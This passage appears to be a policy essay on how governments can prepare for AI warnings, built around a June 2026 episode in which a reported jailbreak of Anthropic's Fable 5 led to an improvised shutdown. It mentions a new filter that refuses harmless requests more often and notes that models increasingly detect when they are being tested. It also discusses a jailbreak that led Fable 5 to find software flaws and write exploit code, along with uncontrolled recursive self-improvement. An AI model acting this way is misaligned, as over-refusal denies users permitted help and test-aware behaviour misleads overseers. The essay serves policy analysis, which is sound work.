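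*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence that such rules matter. It reports a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In the experiment, auditors worked for randomly assigned factories, received their pay from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

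Pollution is easier to measure than the chance that an AI system will escape control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could verify cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A license granted today could give official approval to tests that soon prove worthless. If every verifier had to use the same official tests, they would all miss the same dangers.

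Verifiers could begin with questions that have factual answers, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all of its agents, whether its public report agrees with the private one, and how soon it told the people its agents had affected. METR found the discrepancy in Anthropic's August report by making this sort of comparison. A verifier required to check incident records every week could also have asked why nobody had called the Philadelphia police.

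## Preparing for AI warnings that fail

Better verifiers would still miss some dangers, and officials would still disbelieve some correct reports. If Richard Betts was right that this happens under any structure, a government must also decide in advance what to do when a warning never comes, comes too late, or isn't believed by its leaders. The United States had made few such decisions by June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to shut down two AI models. Officials believed a warning immediately but had no agreed way to check it.

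### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners, who could use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Within about a day, on the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users'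 nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government had never before applied export controls to AI models or access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The public still does not know exactly what the government knew. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company believed the order was based on Amazon's report, which described Fable 5 finding several software flaws and writing code to exploit one of them. Nothing public shows whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the report before Lutnick acted.

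Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak worked but disputed that it was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. It also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center, then called CAISI, judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from these results, but outsiders could repeat much of the comparison because some of the other models came from its competitors.

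Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a release. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company objected to the procedure and wanted Congress to set one in law.

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On June 26 it let a list of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick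 notice of serious jailbreaks.

Lutnick's stated reasons for lifting the restrictions were too vague for another company to use in judging whether its own model was safe enough to release. DW reports that he lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. He also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

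### Rules made up on the day

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed the order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. It explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement, so officials could not use it to impose a milder restriction on a company that disagreed with them. The export rules they used instead may not apply because, as Rasser notes, a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court on June 23.

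Nobody had agreed who should check a reported jailbreak, how serious it had to be to justify a restriction, how long the restriction could last or what a company had to do to end it. Hersman compares the result to a "pickup game" in which players invent the rules as they go. Amazon could have reported to a hub like the one Rosen and Covino propose instead of to the Treasury secretary, but the hub would have faced the same unanswered questions.

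Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four scores measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could learn the technique. The first score addresses the main dispute in June, which was whether Fable 5 had done anything that weaker models could not. But AI companies should not be the only ones to write a scale that the government uses to decide when to restrict them.

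An improvised shutdown can also discourage the next warning. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that a developer who finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to tell the administration. The government would then lose time it needs to prepare defenses.

### Triggers and a council on call

A month before the shutdown, Rosen and Covino had proposed setting triggers, which are observable conditions, fixed in advance, that set off stated responses. The intelligence director's office would work with the testing center and the National Cyber Director to choose measurable signs that AI is approaching a dangerous level. They and the National Security Council would match these signs to responses such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defenses.

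For example, the government might decide in advance to release money for automated patching the same week a foreign model becomes able to break into a particular test network. Analysts would not have to persuade the president first, which removes the step where leaders hear a warning and wait for a clearer one. Someone would still have to collect the evidence and judge it correctly.

In the earlier example, agencies warned correctly before 80 percent of attacks and leaders acted in time on half of those warnings, so the country avoided surprise in 40 percent of cases. If triggers led leaders to act in time on 90 percent of the warnings, the country would avoid surprise in 72 percent of cases. Triggers could not raise the figure above 80 percent, because they don't help when agencies miss an attack.

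Triggers also turn more false alarms into action. If the agencies raise a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet years, leaders who act on half of them respond needlessly in 2.5 percent of those years, and a trigger that works nine times in ten raises this to 4.5 percent. The government should therefore automate only responses whose harm it could tolerate if the alarm were false. Extra spending on network defenses would be much easier to tolerate than a worldwide shutdown.

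The same memo proposes a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) for events that nobody foresaw. An AI incident above a set level of severity would activate the council, which could then quickly call in outside experts from a reserve corps whose members already had security clearances. This would shorten the time needed to judge what is happening, and it would not require a forecast because the council would act only after an incident had begun.

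In June, such experts might have spent the weekend testing Amazon's claim. However, under the memo the council can convene experts and assess response plans but cannot order a response, so a leader could still ignore its advice. The council also cannot meet about an incident its members have not heard of, and Australia's government did not hear of the Medicare breach for months.

### Steps between nothing and a shutdown

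Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency, built on the existing testing center, with a range of remedies:

| What the review finds | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Require a patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Allow release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can get around | Impose temporary restrictions, control access and require fixes |
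| An acute threat to national security | Issue an emergency order, begin a classified review and involve other agencies |

The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before its release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check that claim against what it already knew about the model, and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency got independent confirmation and published a written finding within 30 days.

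Having a milder remedy than a shutdown makes it sensible for officials to act on much weaker warnings, and it makes a needless shutdown less likely. Suppose an attack using a jailbreak would do $500 million of damage. A patch with monitoring costs $2 million and prevents 60 percent of the damage, while a shutdown costs $100 million and prevents 95 percent. If a shutdown is the only remedy, officials should act only if they think an attack is at least 21 percent likely. If they can also order the patch, they should do so when the likelihood is between about 0.7 and 56 percent, and order the shutdown only above that.

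Under this plan, a 72-hour review of Amazon's report would have ended on Monday, June 15. If the reviewers had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was narrow, they would have required a patch and monitoring. The actual dispute ended similarly, with a new filter and a promise to watch for risks, but only after the public had gone 18 days without access.

Critics of such an agency expect the industry to capture it. Rasser answers that a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary had just shut down another company's product, and that an agency with fixed terms and public findings would be harder to influence. The comparison is fair, although an agency that companies learn to influence could favor them for years.

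A more immediate problem is that the testing center had only about 30 staff in July. Under another proposed framework, developers may release a model if the center does not finish testing it by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this makes the testing requirement depend on the center having enough staff. Rasser's emergency orders have a similar weakness, because an overworked agency could let a restriction on a dangerous model lapse. Rasser accepts this because he puts the burden of proof on the government, which protects companies from another unexplained shutdown but exposes everyone else to some risk.

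### Waiting before a stronger model builds the next

Rasser's proposed reviews cover models on sale to the public. A company can also use a new model internally to help build a better one, and outsiders may not know that it exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

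The wait would begin without anyone having to predict, notice or report a danger. It would give people time for the slow work of collecting and judging information before an undiscovered fault passes to the next model. Recent cases suggest how long that takes: three days for the UK institute's security alert, two months for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and 11 weeks for METR's study of research speed. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for all three, but a 14-day wait only for the first.

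Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own voluntary experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. With one wait per generation, the total would be 12 weeks.

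Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress. If companies observed a 14-day wait throughout, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland supports the longer wait as a first step but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China.

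A short delay to AI progress can still be useful if assessors spend it testing the new model. If nobody has the access or staff to test it, the company will start using the model after 14 or 90 days knowing little more about it than when the delay began.

### The case against fixed triggers

The inevitability argument applies to these measures too, because people must design them and carry them out. A trigger depends on a measurement, and Rosen and Covino concede that the measurements are poor. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, new models quickly outgrow the benchmarks, and current methods cannot adequately measure how well safeguards work. If the warning and the trigger rely on the same flawed test, both can fail at once. Companies may also have a stake in the result, as Anthropic did when it measured its own research speedup.

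Officials can also set a trigger in the wrong place. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out in its comments on a draft California report that most of the traits that matter increase gradually, so nothing special happens when a model crosses a particular threshold. It added that thresholds go out of date. For example, a rule based on the amount of computing used to train a model may miss a later model that reaches the same ability with less.

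LawAI nevertheless defends thresholds, because governments face this difficulty in every field and use thresholds anyway. Officials can revise them as the technology changes. Driving at 65 miles an hour is not much more dangerous than driving at 64, for example, but drivers and the police need a specific speed limit. The comparison is weaker for AI, where a threshold may become obsolete within months and nobody has decades of accident records to help set the next one.

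The hardest objection is that leaders can waive a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. The administration disclaimed licensing on June 2 but was demanding a license on June 12. A company can change its voluntary limits even more easily. Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model until at least January, and Amodei says the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei has not said what would satisfy the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept to the condition.

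Defenders can reply that a waiver is much easier to see when a written rule exists. Under Rasser's plan, officials would have to publish an unclassified finding, and a court could review it. A president could still refuse to act, but would have to do so on the record. Lifland doubts that any procedure can remove disputed judgments about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

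This reply is convincing for the small steps, which leaders have little reason to waive. It is less convincing for an expensive step, such as stopping a company from training its most valuable model during a race with China, because leaders will be under the greatest pressure to waive the most important triggers.

Some preparations don't have to wait for a warning. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. Defenders of important software may have needed only a few weeks to patch their systems after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. Vaccines and resilient buildings take far longer, so an emergency council that first meets after a biological attack cannot make up for the lost time.

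*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a similar argument about government. It recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now but building the capacity to regulate, because there won't be time to build it once the danger is clear. Someone still has to predict which kinds of disaster are worth preparing for, since money spent on biology can't be spent on computer security, but nobody has to predict when a disaster will happen or which AI model will cause it. Stockpiled masks would also help in a natural pandemic.
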